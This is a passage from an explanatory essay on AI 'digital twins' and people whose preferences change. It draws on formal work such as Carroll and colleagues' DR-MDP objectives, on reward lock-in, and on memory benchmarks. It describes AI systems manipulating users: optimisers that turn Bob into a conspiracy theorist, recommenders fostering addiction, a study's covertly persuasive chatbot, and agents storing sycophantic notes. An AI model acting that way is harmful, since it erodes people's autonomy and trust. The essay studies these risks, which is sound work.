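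### One life, and one role

According to the encyclopedia, Paul later objected that Pettigrew's method treats our future selves like other people, which seems the wrong way to think about one's own life. Schechtman (2007) argues in *Diversity in unity* that we have to think of them both as others and as ourselves. Lives have divisions, so a parent in mid-career may look back on her college years as if they belonged to somebody else. A decision about the distant future also has to be made twice, because the later self must choose it again when the time comes. To plan, we therefore have to treat that later self somewhat like another person, but we would have no reason to make the effort unless we also thought of that person as ourselves.

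The young Russian does only half of this. He treats his older self as an opponent and tries to leave him no choice. Fernando could instead record why he cares about charity and ask the twin to show him those reasons when he retires. He might still choose his children, but he would be responding to his younger self's reasons rather than ignoring them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this literature to argue that preference matching can't guide an AI system that assists someone for years. Once a person's values really change, "the person's preferences" no longer refers to a single set of preferences. If the system follows only the current preferences, it may manipulate them. If it averages over the person's selves at different times, it has to decide how much weight to give each self, and it ignores the practical unity that Korsgaard and Schechtman describe.

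Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role. A general assistant should be what people would consider a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain about someone's preferences or assume that a preference from one situation carries over to another. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and leaves the person's values free to change. They admit that society will have to decide exactly what these standards are.

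This suits a twin that acts for someone better than permanently committing to one version does, but it leaves two gaps. First, an assistant can stay neutral only while there is time to consult the person. A twin that has to answer within the hour must use some version of them, and it would be reasonable for it to use the present self's settled views and standing commitments. Second, not every twin is an assistant. A historian who asks DigiDan what Dennett thought in the 1980s wants an accurate imitation of Dennett in his forties, and including his later views would make it less accurate.

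### Keeping an old version on purpose

An old version is easiest to justify as a record, which needs no authority because nobody acts on it. Om Malik uses his bot this way. The record mainly needs a date. Someone who wants a record of themselves at 40 would do better to build the twin at 40, or to train it only on what they had written by then, to avoid blending many versions of themselves.

A Ulysses contract gives an old version of a person real power, because the person asks others to hold them to a decision and ignore their later pleas. The name comes from the Greek hero whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Parfit's example is a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The smoker can't cancel the promise by begging, and we can explain why without a theory of successive selves, since addiction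 clouds his judgement. The same goes for extreme pain, stress or temptation, but not for the Russian, who has calmly changed his mind.

A gambler could use a twin in this way by telling it to refuse any payment to a betting site. A bank could enforce that rule without a twin, but a twin could also handle cases the gambler didn't foresee, such as a sudden loan to a friend who bets. An old snapshot is an advantage here because the twin should represent what the gambler wanted when he made the agreement.

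It is hard to tell a craving from a change of mind. A twin that treated every disagreement with the snapshot as clouded judgement would never release anyone from an agreement. One solution is to let the gambler cancel the agreement at any time, but have the cancellation take effect two weeks later. Most cravings will pass in that time, and if he has made a considered decision, he should still want to cancel. A delay can't help if the person's judgement will never recover, as in advanced dementia.

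An old version could also serve as a moral adviser. In 2024, Giubilini and colleagues proposed an adviser called iSAGE, a "digital ethical twin" that people could consult while making a decision. Its advice would rest on a person's "own evolving set of values and beliefs", as quoted by Annoni and colleagues. iSAGE is therefore supposed to keep up with its owner, which is useful but also has a less obvious drawback. Suppose a manager becomes slightly more willing each year to mislead her customers. An adviser that updates with her may approve of every step, while one built on her views from ten years ago would object.

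The older adviser would produce an equally firm objection if she had given up a prejudice, because the objection shows only that she has changed. Hedden's principle suggests that she should weigh it as she would another person's, according to how good her younger self's judgement was and what she knew then. It might be most useful to consult both versions and look at where they disagree. The old objection loses much of its force if she can explain what she has learned since, but her younger self may be right if her only reason is that everyone in her industry does it.

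## What goes wrong when an AI optimises for one version of a person?

A twin that acts for its person or advises them can also change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. So far this resembles the gambler's agreement with his twin. But suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. The assistant will then soothe her, and she will end up truly content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

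### A model in which the person can change

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a system that makes a series of choices. It has a set of states *s* (ways the world can be) and a set of actions *a*. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for how good each step is. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. Only R represents the person's preferences, and it never changes.

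A dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else about them that affects how they would rate a step. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each version of the person can also rate steps that only another version will live through. For example, a sober person can have views about what should happen to them when drunk.

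A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every version of the person. In symbols, no policy π maximises E[Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})], summed over the H steps, for every θ the person could reach. The versions of Alice disagree about the best policy, so somebody has to decide which versions' ratings her assistant should use.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

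In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to normal. The two versions of Bob rate each step as follows.

| | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

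Ordinary Bob thinks the AI should never show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but conspiracy-theorist Bob thinks it always should. It is therefore unclear which Bob's preferences the AI should follow.

Suppose the AI scores each step by how Bob rates it at the time. The first act of influence scores −100, because Bob is still his ordinary self when he rates it. Each later one scores 100, because he has become a conspiracy theorist. Over H steps, influencing him scores −100 + 100(H − 1), while leaving him alone scores 10H. With two steps, that is 0 against 20, so the AI should leave him alone. With three steps, it is 100 against 30, and influencing him scores higher at every longer horizon too.

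The same thing can happen whenever changing someone lowers the score once and raises it from then on. In Bob's case, the first step loses 110 points compared with leaving him alone, and each later step gains 90. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person who has two possible cognitive states and can't change back. If the changed person's ratings are higher on average in the long run, changing them always scores higher over a long enough horizon.

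Ordinary Bob's −100 is arguably too small, because if he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should object more strongly the longer it would last. But if he can strengthen his objection to block the influence, the other Bob can raise his own number to restore it, and neither has a reason to stop.

Another suggestion is to treat θ as part of the world's state and write one reward function for the whole state. Carroll and colleagues reply that this either amounts to using the current self's ratings or leaves open which self's ratings to use.

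The numbers alone don't determine what the AI should do either. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in a different story, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. When she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates the nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana, but a formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

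### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system that serves a person who can change. The table shows what the system should do for Bob under each objective if he starts out as ordinary Bob and the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What the AI does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self he is at each step | Influences him |
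| Final | The self he is at the end | Influences him |
| Initial | The self he is at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Natural-shift | The selves he would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | The self he is at each step, but the AI may not alter how he develops | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | His current self, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | One self that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice |
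| ParetoUD | Every self he could become, each with a veto | Leaves him alone |

Five of the eight leave Bob alone, but they run into trouble elsewhere.

The real-time objective resembles training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time, since users click according to what they like at that moment. This objective can favour influence that every version of the person opposes. Suppose someone rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, but after being influenced rates the first at 25 and the second at 20. Both selves would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone scores 50, while influencing them on every step but the last scores 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185. The AI changes the person only because the new self rates both options higher. The comparison assumes that the two selves' ratings are on the same scale, which was also a problem for averaging over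 selves.

The final objective counts only the views of the self that the AI has had the most time to shape, although it has some appeal because people often judge things better in hindsight. It favours influencing Bob even over a single step, because conspiracy-theorist Bob rates that step 100 in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's finished answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters judge an answer after it has affected them, which may help explain why chatbots flatter people. Such comparisons between training methods and objectives depend on simplifying assumptions, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

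The natural-shift objective lets the person's standards develop as they would have without the AI, but people don't always develop well by themselves. Under this objective, a tutor gets no credit for teaching a student to enjoy mathematics if the student would never have come to enjoy it alone.

The constrained objective goes further and forbids the AI from changing how the person would have developed. A therapy chatbot could hardly do its job under that rule. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy the rule allows is to do nothing.

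The myopic objective removes any reward for changing the person's future ratings, but a system that looks only one step ahead also doesn't account for harm it causes later. For example, it will show misleading headlines that get a reader's attention even if they later destroy the reader's trust in its recommendations. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid this problem, but longer horizons also let a system learn that it can make people addicted.

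It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender picks each video to maximise the predicted length of the whole viewing session, and its developer keeps retraining it on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if its predictions are accurate enough, the recommender will eventually choose videos as if it had planned the whole session.

The privileged objective works if the designer picks the right self. That choice seems easy for Bob, but people will disagree about Diana, and a system with millions of users will encounter many cases its designer never considered.

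The last objective is ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the total that version θ of the person would give to policy π. The AI may use π only if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that it couldn't improve for one version without making it worse for another. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either. This is the only one of the eight objectives that guarantees no version of the person would be better off without the AI. However, a single dissenting version can block everything. That seems right when ordinary Bob vetoes any influence, but it also lets tired Diana veto every nudge.

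### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

The initial objective is the one that a frozen twin resembles most. Under this objective, a developer learns what a person wants at the start and then trains a system to pursue it. The system gains nothing from altering wants it has already recorded, so one might expect it to leave the person's later wants alone.

But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records what he wants. The optimal policy is then to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he stops wanting them, to turn him into a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

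Lock-in can happen with things much less dramatic than a conspiracy theory. In one of the paper's examples, a player and a robot deliver onions and plates of soup in a cooking video game, and the player comes to enjoy whichever job they do. If the player starts out caring only about plates, a robot that serves their initial self should stop them from ever delivering an onion, because one delivery would make them enjoy onions more. A robot that serves the player's real-time self may instead block the plates until the player learns to like onions. Each plate of soup takes three onions, so a player who likes onions can score more points.

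Serving the initial self can also push a person away from that self. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him, and according to his present ratings it should. Once Derek becomes a poet, he hates it and rates each step at −10, but an assistant that still uses his old ratings keeps encouraging him. After 50 such steps, his later self's ratings total −500, and larger numbers in the example could make that total as bad as we like.

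The assistant leaves Derek alone under the real-time, constrained and ParetoUD objectives, but it can push him into poetry under all the others. This is less obviously a mistake than in Bob's case, because Derek wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy. But it seems wrong that the assistant keeps pushing him after he has tried poetry and hated it.

Carroll and colleagues warn that recording a person's wants again from time to time may not be enough, because a person who is locked in may just repeat the wants that the system has kept in place. Suppose Bob has become a conspiracy theorist. He has a 5 percent chance of returning to normal at each step, and when he does, the AI turns him back into a conspiracy theorist one step later. He will be normal for about one step in 21, so a developer who records his wants again at a random moment will have about a 95 percent chance of finding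 a conspiracy theorist who wants more of the same.

### When a twin learns from a person it has influenced

A twin that only imitates its person has no score to maximise, so none of the eight objectives describes it exactly, but it can still cause lock-in. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, so a twin influences its person if their wants develop differently because of it, even if nobody intended that.

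Suppose Priya's twin picks 20 articles for her every morning, based on what she read last year. She used to read mostly about economics, but she has become equally interested in climate science. The twin offers her 18 articles on economics and two on climate, and she reads half of each, which is nine on economics and one on climate. If the developer updates the twin from her reading history, 90 percent of what she reads will be economics, so she will appear not to have changed. The update misses the change even though the data is new, because the old twin selected the articles she could choose from.

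In this case, the developer could detect the change by also recording what the twin offered. That record would show that Priya read half the articles on each subject, which suggests she likes the subjects equally. Offering a few articles at random would also help. Neither measure would work if months of reading about economics had revived her old interest. The twin would then match her present tastes, but partly because it had helped create them.

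This complicates the advice to check a twin against what its person says now. Suppose a group of twins match their owners perfectly at first. If 10 percent of the owners would have changed their minds on some question without a twin, but only 6 percent do with one, the twins will still match 94 percent of the owners instead of 90, because having a twin kept some people from changing. Researchers would need a comparison group without twins to detect this.

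Asking for the owner's approval doesn't entirely avoid the problem. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was initially weak. If a twin drafts an opinion for its owner and she approves it without much thought, she may hold that opinion more firmly afterwards.

### How much can an AI change someone's views?

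Real people are harder to change than Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist in one step. The best evidence comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they gave some people's chatbots a hidden instruction to argue against their user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only where the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else kept the ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

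Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On the question of whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift could easily be zero, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

The covert argument did so little partly because people rarely encountered it. Basic income came up in about 3.4 percent of the conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never saw a mention of it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. But more exposure didn't seem to help. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings got more than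 twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. This gives companies some reason to avoid covert persuasion, although participants knew they might encounter persuasive material.

The result suggests that a twin which occasionally slips an opinion into a conversation about something else won't change its owner much. But people consult a personal adviser about the decisions that matter to them, so they raise the topic themselves and may discuss it at length, which is closer to the open conversation. We don't know how much of the 21 points lasted, because Velez and colleagues measured it straight afterwards. In an earlier test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably.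 This moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

The experiment also tested whether an AI can push people away from their views. Lock-in keeps people's views where they are, which would be much harder to detect. Suppose 2 percent of people would make a lasting change on some question within two years, and a twin halves that to 1 percent. Even if people's answers contained no noise, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An eight-week study would be very unlikely to detect it, so we can conclude very little from the lack of evidence for lock-in.

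### Which changes are legitimate?

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A twin can fail its person in either way. A developer who worries only about manipulation may overlook the second failure and build a twin that keeps its owner from changing.

One way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones is to look at how the change happened rather than at what the person ends up wanting. Suppose Nina and Omar both come to support a wealth tax. Nina asked her twin for the best arguments on each side and thought about them for a month. Omar's twin hid every article against the tax from him for a year. Only Nina knew what was influencing her and could have stopped or redirected it.

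This test gives the right answer for Nina and Omar, but other cases are harder. Someone may have good reason to enter a strict rehabilitation programme because it takes away their power to leave early. Control isn't always enough either, since the manager who slid into misleading her customers controlled each step. A recommender system might draw someone into a new hobby without hiding anything or aiming at that result, and it isn't clear whether that change is legitimate. A legitimate change can still be bad, since people can adopt cruel views freely and with all the facts.

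Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways in which preferences change, including adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and deliberate choice. A twin should probably follow changes that come from learning and reflection. It is less clear that it should follow adaptation, since someone may stop wanting a thing only because they can't have it. Keswani and colleagues point out that the cause of a change also affects the choice of method. Giving recent answers more weight makes sense if the person has legitimately changed, but if their answers are just noisy, the developer needs a method that is robust to noise.

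### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran think trying to avoid influence altogether is hopeless, because any system people use for long will shape what they want. They propose limiting the influence instead, an approach they call Constructive Alignment.

Kanwal and Tran's model has more parts than a DR-MDP. It divides preferences, θ, into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. It separately represents the person's beliefs about the world, *b*, and the interaction structure, *m*, which covers how a system presents options and asks questions. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints called meta-preferences.

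Inner coherence limits how much the layers of a person's preferences conflict. If D_t is the conflict at time t, the constraint is Σ γ^t D_t ≤ ε, where γ ≤ 1 can give later conflicts less weight and ε is the amount of conflict allowed. Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end, wouldn't much prefer that things had gone differently. Under epistemic integrity, the system must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, at least where those beliefs affect what they want. Under empowerment, the system should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

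The fifth constraint, bounded influence, is the most relevant to lock-in and manipulation. It compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have had under some baseline, such as not using the system. The gap must never exceed δ, and the sum of the gaps over time must not exceed a budget, B. Suppose Maria's support for denser housing would rise steadily from 4 to 5 over ten weeks without her twin, but rises steadily from 4 to 7 with it. The gap grows by 0.2 a week and reaches 2 in week ten. The weekly gaps add up to 0.2 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11, so the twin satisfies the constraint if δ is at least 2 and B is at least 11.

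Treating beliefs separately is an improvement because it distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, which have identical numbers in a DR-MDP. In this model, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist breaks the rule of epistemic integrity because it gives him false beliefs, while nudging Diana to exercise needn't give her any.

The other constraints have weaknesses. Reflective endorsement relies on the final self's judgment, so Bob, now a conspiracy theorist, could endorse what happened to him. Inner coherence could count against moral growth, because a manager who starts to feel guilty about misleading her customers is more conflicted than one who has stopped caring.

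The formula for bounded influence also doesn't do all that Kanwal and Tran intend. They introduce δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap. If the gap between Maria's two paths opened to 2 in the first week and stayed there, the system would pass the same test, though the total would rise from 11 to 20 and might exceed the budget. And because the formula compares averages, a system equally likely to push someone from 4 down to 1 or up to 7 would count as having no influence.

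There is also a risk of blocking good influence. If Maria's twin tells her truthfully how far rents have fallen nearby, her rating may jump by three points. In theory, the model would record a change in her beliefs, not her preferences. But nobody can observe preferences directly, so Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing people's likely actions instead. By that measure, Maria's well-informed change of mind could look just like manipulation.

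They acknowledge that the proposal is a sketch. It doesn't specify the baseline, the tolerances or how to measure conflict between layers, all of which involve value judgements. They are also more critical of ParetoUD than its definition warrants. Inaction always passes ParetoUD's test because the test compares every policy with inaction. They say it passes because it leaves the person's preferences unchanged, but people keep changing when the AI does nothing. Their practical complaint is still fair, since ParetoUD lets a system do less the more a person's possible selves disagree.

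The choice of baseline matters most for people who are already in a bad situation. If someone's addiction is getting worse, a twin that stays close to what would have happened anyway will help it get worse. Kanwal and Tran accept that intervention may be necessary in such cases, but they don't say who should decide. They also suggest that the requirements should depend on how much influence a system has. A twin that fills in market surveys may have to meet hardly any of them, while one that chooses its owner's news, drafts her letters and advises her on her marriage would have to meet many.

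## Can stored memories keep a twin up to date?

The usual way to update an outdated twin in 2026 is to leave its weights alone and keep a written record of the person, which the model reads in its context. The record can be a page of notes, a list of dated entries or an archive of past conversations. The owner can read and correct it in seconds, which nobody can do with weights. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) describes a similar system at Spotify, which generates plain-language profiles of the musical tastes of millions of listeners. The profiles have trouble with negation and short-term changes in taste, both of which are important in a record of someone who keeps changing.

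### The life cycle of a stored preference

Suppose Leo's twin books restaurants for him. In January he tells it that he loves steakhouses, and in June he stops eating meat. Booking a suitable table in July depends on five steps, any of which can fail: the twin must record what he said, revise the January entry, retire anything that no longer applies, retrieve the right entry and use it sensibly.

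The note may be wrong from the start. Leo may have said only that he wanted a steak that evening, or that he was choosing a restaurant for his father. Software that condenses conversations into notes can turn either remark into "Leo loves steakhouses".

When Leo gives up meat, the simplest update is to replace the old entry with "Leo is a vegetarian". This keeps the record consistent but loses the history. If he goes back to meat after three weeks, the twin has no record of his old favourites. Even while he is vegetarian, the twin can't distinguish him from a lifelong vegetarian, who might want a different kind of restaurant. Appending the new entry keeps the history, but the record contains both "loves steakhouses" and "doesn't eat meat", with nothing to show which is current.

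Dates help, but the newest entry isn't always the right one to follow. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, marks an answer as correct if it follows the newer of two conflicting preferences. This is right when the person's preference has really changed, as in the test. But in the panel surveys, most changes in people's answers didn't last, so a twin that revised Leo's profile after every remark would record a lot of noise.

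Some stored memories should be retired without being replaced. For example, Leo might ask his twin to stop mentioning steak because he still craves it. His preference hasn't changed, but he no longer wants the twin to use it. If the twin deletes the memory but keeps the old conversations, it may later recreate the memory from them.

In June, during a conversation about a farming documentary, Leo mentions that he has given up meat. In July, he asks for a table for his boss's birthday. Retrieval software typically looks for passages that resemble the request, and a January conversation about restaurants may resemble it more than the June one does. If so, the twin retrieves only his old preference.

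Even with the right entry in its context, the twin may ignore it or apply it too widely. For example, it might apply Leo's food preferences to his boss, who may want a steak. Shi (2026), in *Weaver*, warns that systems easily conflate preferences that people expressed under different conditions. A stored preference can also affect answers on unrelated subjects. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compares answers to the same question after changing one line of an assistant's memory, and reports that stored preferences can make the assistant leave out information the user needs for a decision, without saying so.

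### Records with evidence, scope and status

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to avoid the problems of both overwriting and appending. The system keeps the raw log of conversations. A small language model, the writer, reads the log and the current request and produces a list of records, each with four fields. The claim is a fact or preference, the evidence is the messages that support it, and the scope is the situations where it applies. The status is active, superseded (a later preference has replaced the claim) or retracted (the user has asked the assistant to stop using it). A second model, the agent, reads these records and carries out the request. Leo's records might look like this.

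| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves steakhouses | Two messages in January | Eating out | Superseded |
| Doesn't eat meat | One message in June | Always | Active |
| Wants a table near the station | One message in May | That evening only | Active |

The design follows a standard formula for tracking something that changes out of sight. Let z_t be what the user wants at time t, o_t what the assistant observes at that time, and b_t its belief about z_t. Then

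b_t(z_t) ∝ p(o_t | z_t) ∫ p(z_t | z_{t−1}) b_{t−1}(z_{t−1}) dz_{t−1}

The assistant takes its previous belief, allows for the chance that the user has changed since, and adjusts for the new observation. Suppose it was 95 percent sure that Leo liked steakhouses, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone who liked them has since stopped. If we ignore changes in the other direction, its confidence should drop to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 before it hears anything new. Leo then picks a vegetarian restaurant, which he would do 20 percent of the time if he still liked steakhouses and 80 percent of the time if he didn't. Its confidence should now be (0.855 × 0.2)/(0.855 × 0.2 + 0.145 × 0.8), or about 0.60.

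Lu and colleagues use the formula to decide what a record should contain and then train the writer on examples. HabitusMem doesn't calculate these probabilities itself, so it has no status for an entry that is merely old, even though the formula implies that its confidence in that entry should have fallen.

PersonaMem-v2 has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about simulated users whose preferences sometimes change. An agent using HabitusMem's records answered 53.7 percent correctly, compared with 44.6 percent with no memory, 48.9 percent with the best competing memory system and 56.9 percent with the full history. The records had a median length of only 515 tokens, while the history had about 32,000. In VitaBench 2.0, agents order food or book travel for simulated users. With HabitusMem, the agent succeeded in all four attempts on 13.1 percent of the tasks, about the same as with the full history.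 With a correct profile of the user, it did so on only 11.9 percent, so most failures must have had causes other than missing information about the user.

These results are weaker evidence about changing preferences than they seem. Removing the evidence, scope and status fields lowered accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 by only 1.3 to 1.9 points, depending on the agent. Leaving out the training examples in which the writer revises old records made little difference. Most of the gain came from training the writer to pick out what matters for the current request. The writer also received only about the first fifth of each history. Giving most of that space to the latest messages instead lowered accuracy by three points with one of the agents. The benchmark isn't a good test of keeping up with someone if old messages are more useful on it than new ones.

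A smaller experiment tested the status field directly, with ten questions for each condition. When a later preference had replaced an earlier one, each agent answered nine of the ten correctly. When the user had retracted a preference, one agent answered one correctly and the other two, even though the writer had marked all ten retractions correctly.

One possible reason is that a recorded instruction not to use a preference also puts that preference in the agent's context. But this can be useful. In one PersonaMem-v2 example, a user had asked the assistant to forget that they preferred modernist to colonial architecture. The record included both styles, which helped the agent recognise and reject three replies that mentioned the preference in different words. Lu and colleagues argue that the agent couldn't have done this if the system had deleted the preference.

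### Announced and implied changes

"I no longer eat meat" is an announced change. A change is implied when an event makes an old preference obsolete without the person saying so. Suppose Leo instead mentions that he had a heart attack and his doctor put him on a strict diet. He never brings up steakhouses, so nothing in the log contradicts the January entry, but anyone who knows him would hesitate before booking him a table at one.

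*HORIZONBENCH* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could track preference changes that users only implied, using 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Each user had six months of conversations, generated from a hidden list of preferences. Some life events changed two to five of these preferences at once, and the user mentioned the event but not the new preferences. Models read the whole history, about 163,000 tokens on average, and chose which of five replies suited the user best. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies typically matched the old preference.

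The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8 percent of the time, and ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. When a preference had changed, the models chose the outdated reply in 38 percent of their errors, compared with 25 percent if they had erred at random. The share rose to 48 percent when at most two weeks separated the preference and the question, so the length of the history doesn't explain the bias towards outdated replies.

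But changing preferences don't explain most of the low scores. The models averaged 26.0 percent on questions about changed preferences and 28.9 percent on questions about unchanged ones. Part of the difficulty comes from how the researchers selected the questions. They kept only those that five models all got wrong without the history, which favours questions where the right answer looks wrong. Some of those five models were also among the 25 tested. When the researchers required only three of the five to fail, average accuracy rose by about 12 points.

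The events also may not imply the changes. One simulated user, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia, enjoys comforting stories after a breakup in September. By December, her restaurant has had a fire, she has won a heritage award and she is running for city council. According to the hidden list, she now prefers step-by-step plans, but she could easily still enjoy stories while running for council. The majority vote of human judges matched the intended answer only 56 to 64 percent of the time.

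HorizonBench has no matching questions with announced changes, so it can't show how much easier those are. In the HabitusMem experiment, agents handled nine of ten replaced preferences correctly. This suggests that announced changes are much easier to handle, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

All these models are also at least several months old. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 well-known studies on newer models and found that 44 percent of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34 percent had weakened. The newer models mostly no longer had trouble finding facts in the middle of a long text, but they still had some trouble, though less than before, with questions that require combining two facts. Recognizing an implied change is more like the second task, because the twin has to combine an old preference with a later event.

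A memory system can make implied changes harder to handle. Li and colleagues point out that if it retrieves the most recently stated preference, it will return the outdated one. They suggest retrieving the preference together with the events that may have changed it. Leo's twin could also review its entries after news like a heart attack and mark those that might no longer hold. This is easier than predicting his new tastes, which would require knowing his update rule. The twin only has to identify that a heart attack could affect what he eats, and it can then leave steakhouses off the list until it has more information.

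### Where the information gets lost

*PRAGMA* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information memory systems lose between the original conversation and the reply. It used 100 simulated users, each with a history of about 160,000 tokens and four requests for advice. Two of the four requests depended on how the user had changed along two dimensions over time, so knowing only the user's latest state wasn't enough. The table shows the results for one of these two, in which the user proposed a plan that conflicted with the way they had been changing. The last column multiplies the other three to roughly estimate how much of the relevant evidence reached the reply.

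| System | Evidence kept in storage | Share of stored evidence retrieved | Share of retrieved evidence used in reply | Evidence reaching the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99.1% | 48.9% | 63.3% | 31% |
| Mem0 | 77.5% | 20.1% | 81.2% | 13% |
| SimpleMem | 58.1% | 31.0% | 72.5% | 13% |

A-MEM keeps the original conversations, so it loses almost nothing in storage, but it fails to retrieve half of what it has. The other two compress conversations into short notes. They lose more in storage, but the model makes better use of the evidence they retrieve.

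Another comparison shows how much an accurate summary can help. When GPT-5-mini received exactly the right conversations for requests that fitted the user's history of change, its advice suited that history 78 percent of the time, but only 17 percent of its replies drew properly on the evidence. With a short, accurate summary of the same conversations, these figures rose to 99 and 86 percent. With the entire history, they were only 70 and 8 percent. In the HabitusMem study, full histories beat every memory system on the multiple-choice questions, but those histories were only a fifth as long. The case for a written record therefore gets stronger as a twin's history grows.

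The models also rarely corrected users who misremembered their own past. When a request for advice rested on a mistaken memory, they gave suitable advice at most 13 percent of the time. Warning the models that the user might be wrong raised this to 60–80 percent, and having them look for contradictions before replying raised it to at least 87 percent.

A twin should use that ability carefully. PRAGMA treats a plan that conflicts with someone's past direction as a mistake to correct, which is reasonable for simulated users whose direction the researchers chose. A real person who makes such a plan may have changed again. If Leo has eaten less meat every month and then asks for a steakhouse, his twin could mention the pattern, but it shouldn't assume that he still wants to eat less meat.

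### When notes overstate what someone said

When an agent writes a mistake into its notes, the mistake can outlast the conversation and affect every later one. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested this with 1,600 tasks, 16 models and two programs for running personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a simulated user made a questionable claim during a short chat. The researchers then erased the chat but kept any notes the agent had written, and asked three questions in a new chat.

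In one task, the user insisted that throwing things away is never right and recommended a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent noted that the user preferred this method. When the user later wanted a decluttering guide for a client, the agent told the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

Later answers relied on the claim 68.1 percent of the time when the agent had saved it, and 35.6 percent when it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so the saved claims may have been more persuasive. But within the same task, the difference was still 28.4 percentage points. Newer models relied on the claims less often overall. With Hermes-Agent, the rate fell from 71 percent for GPT-5.5 to 15 percent for GPT-6 Sol. Across the latest models, the rate was still higher when the agent had saved the claim, at 40.8 percent compared with 16.8 percent when it hadn't.

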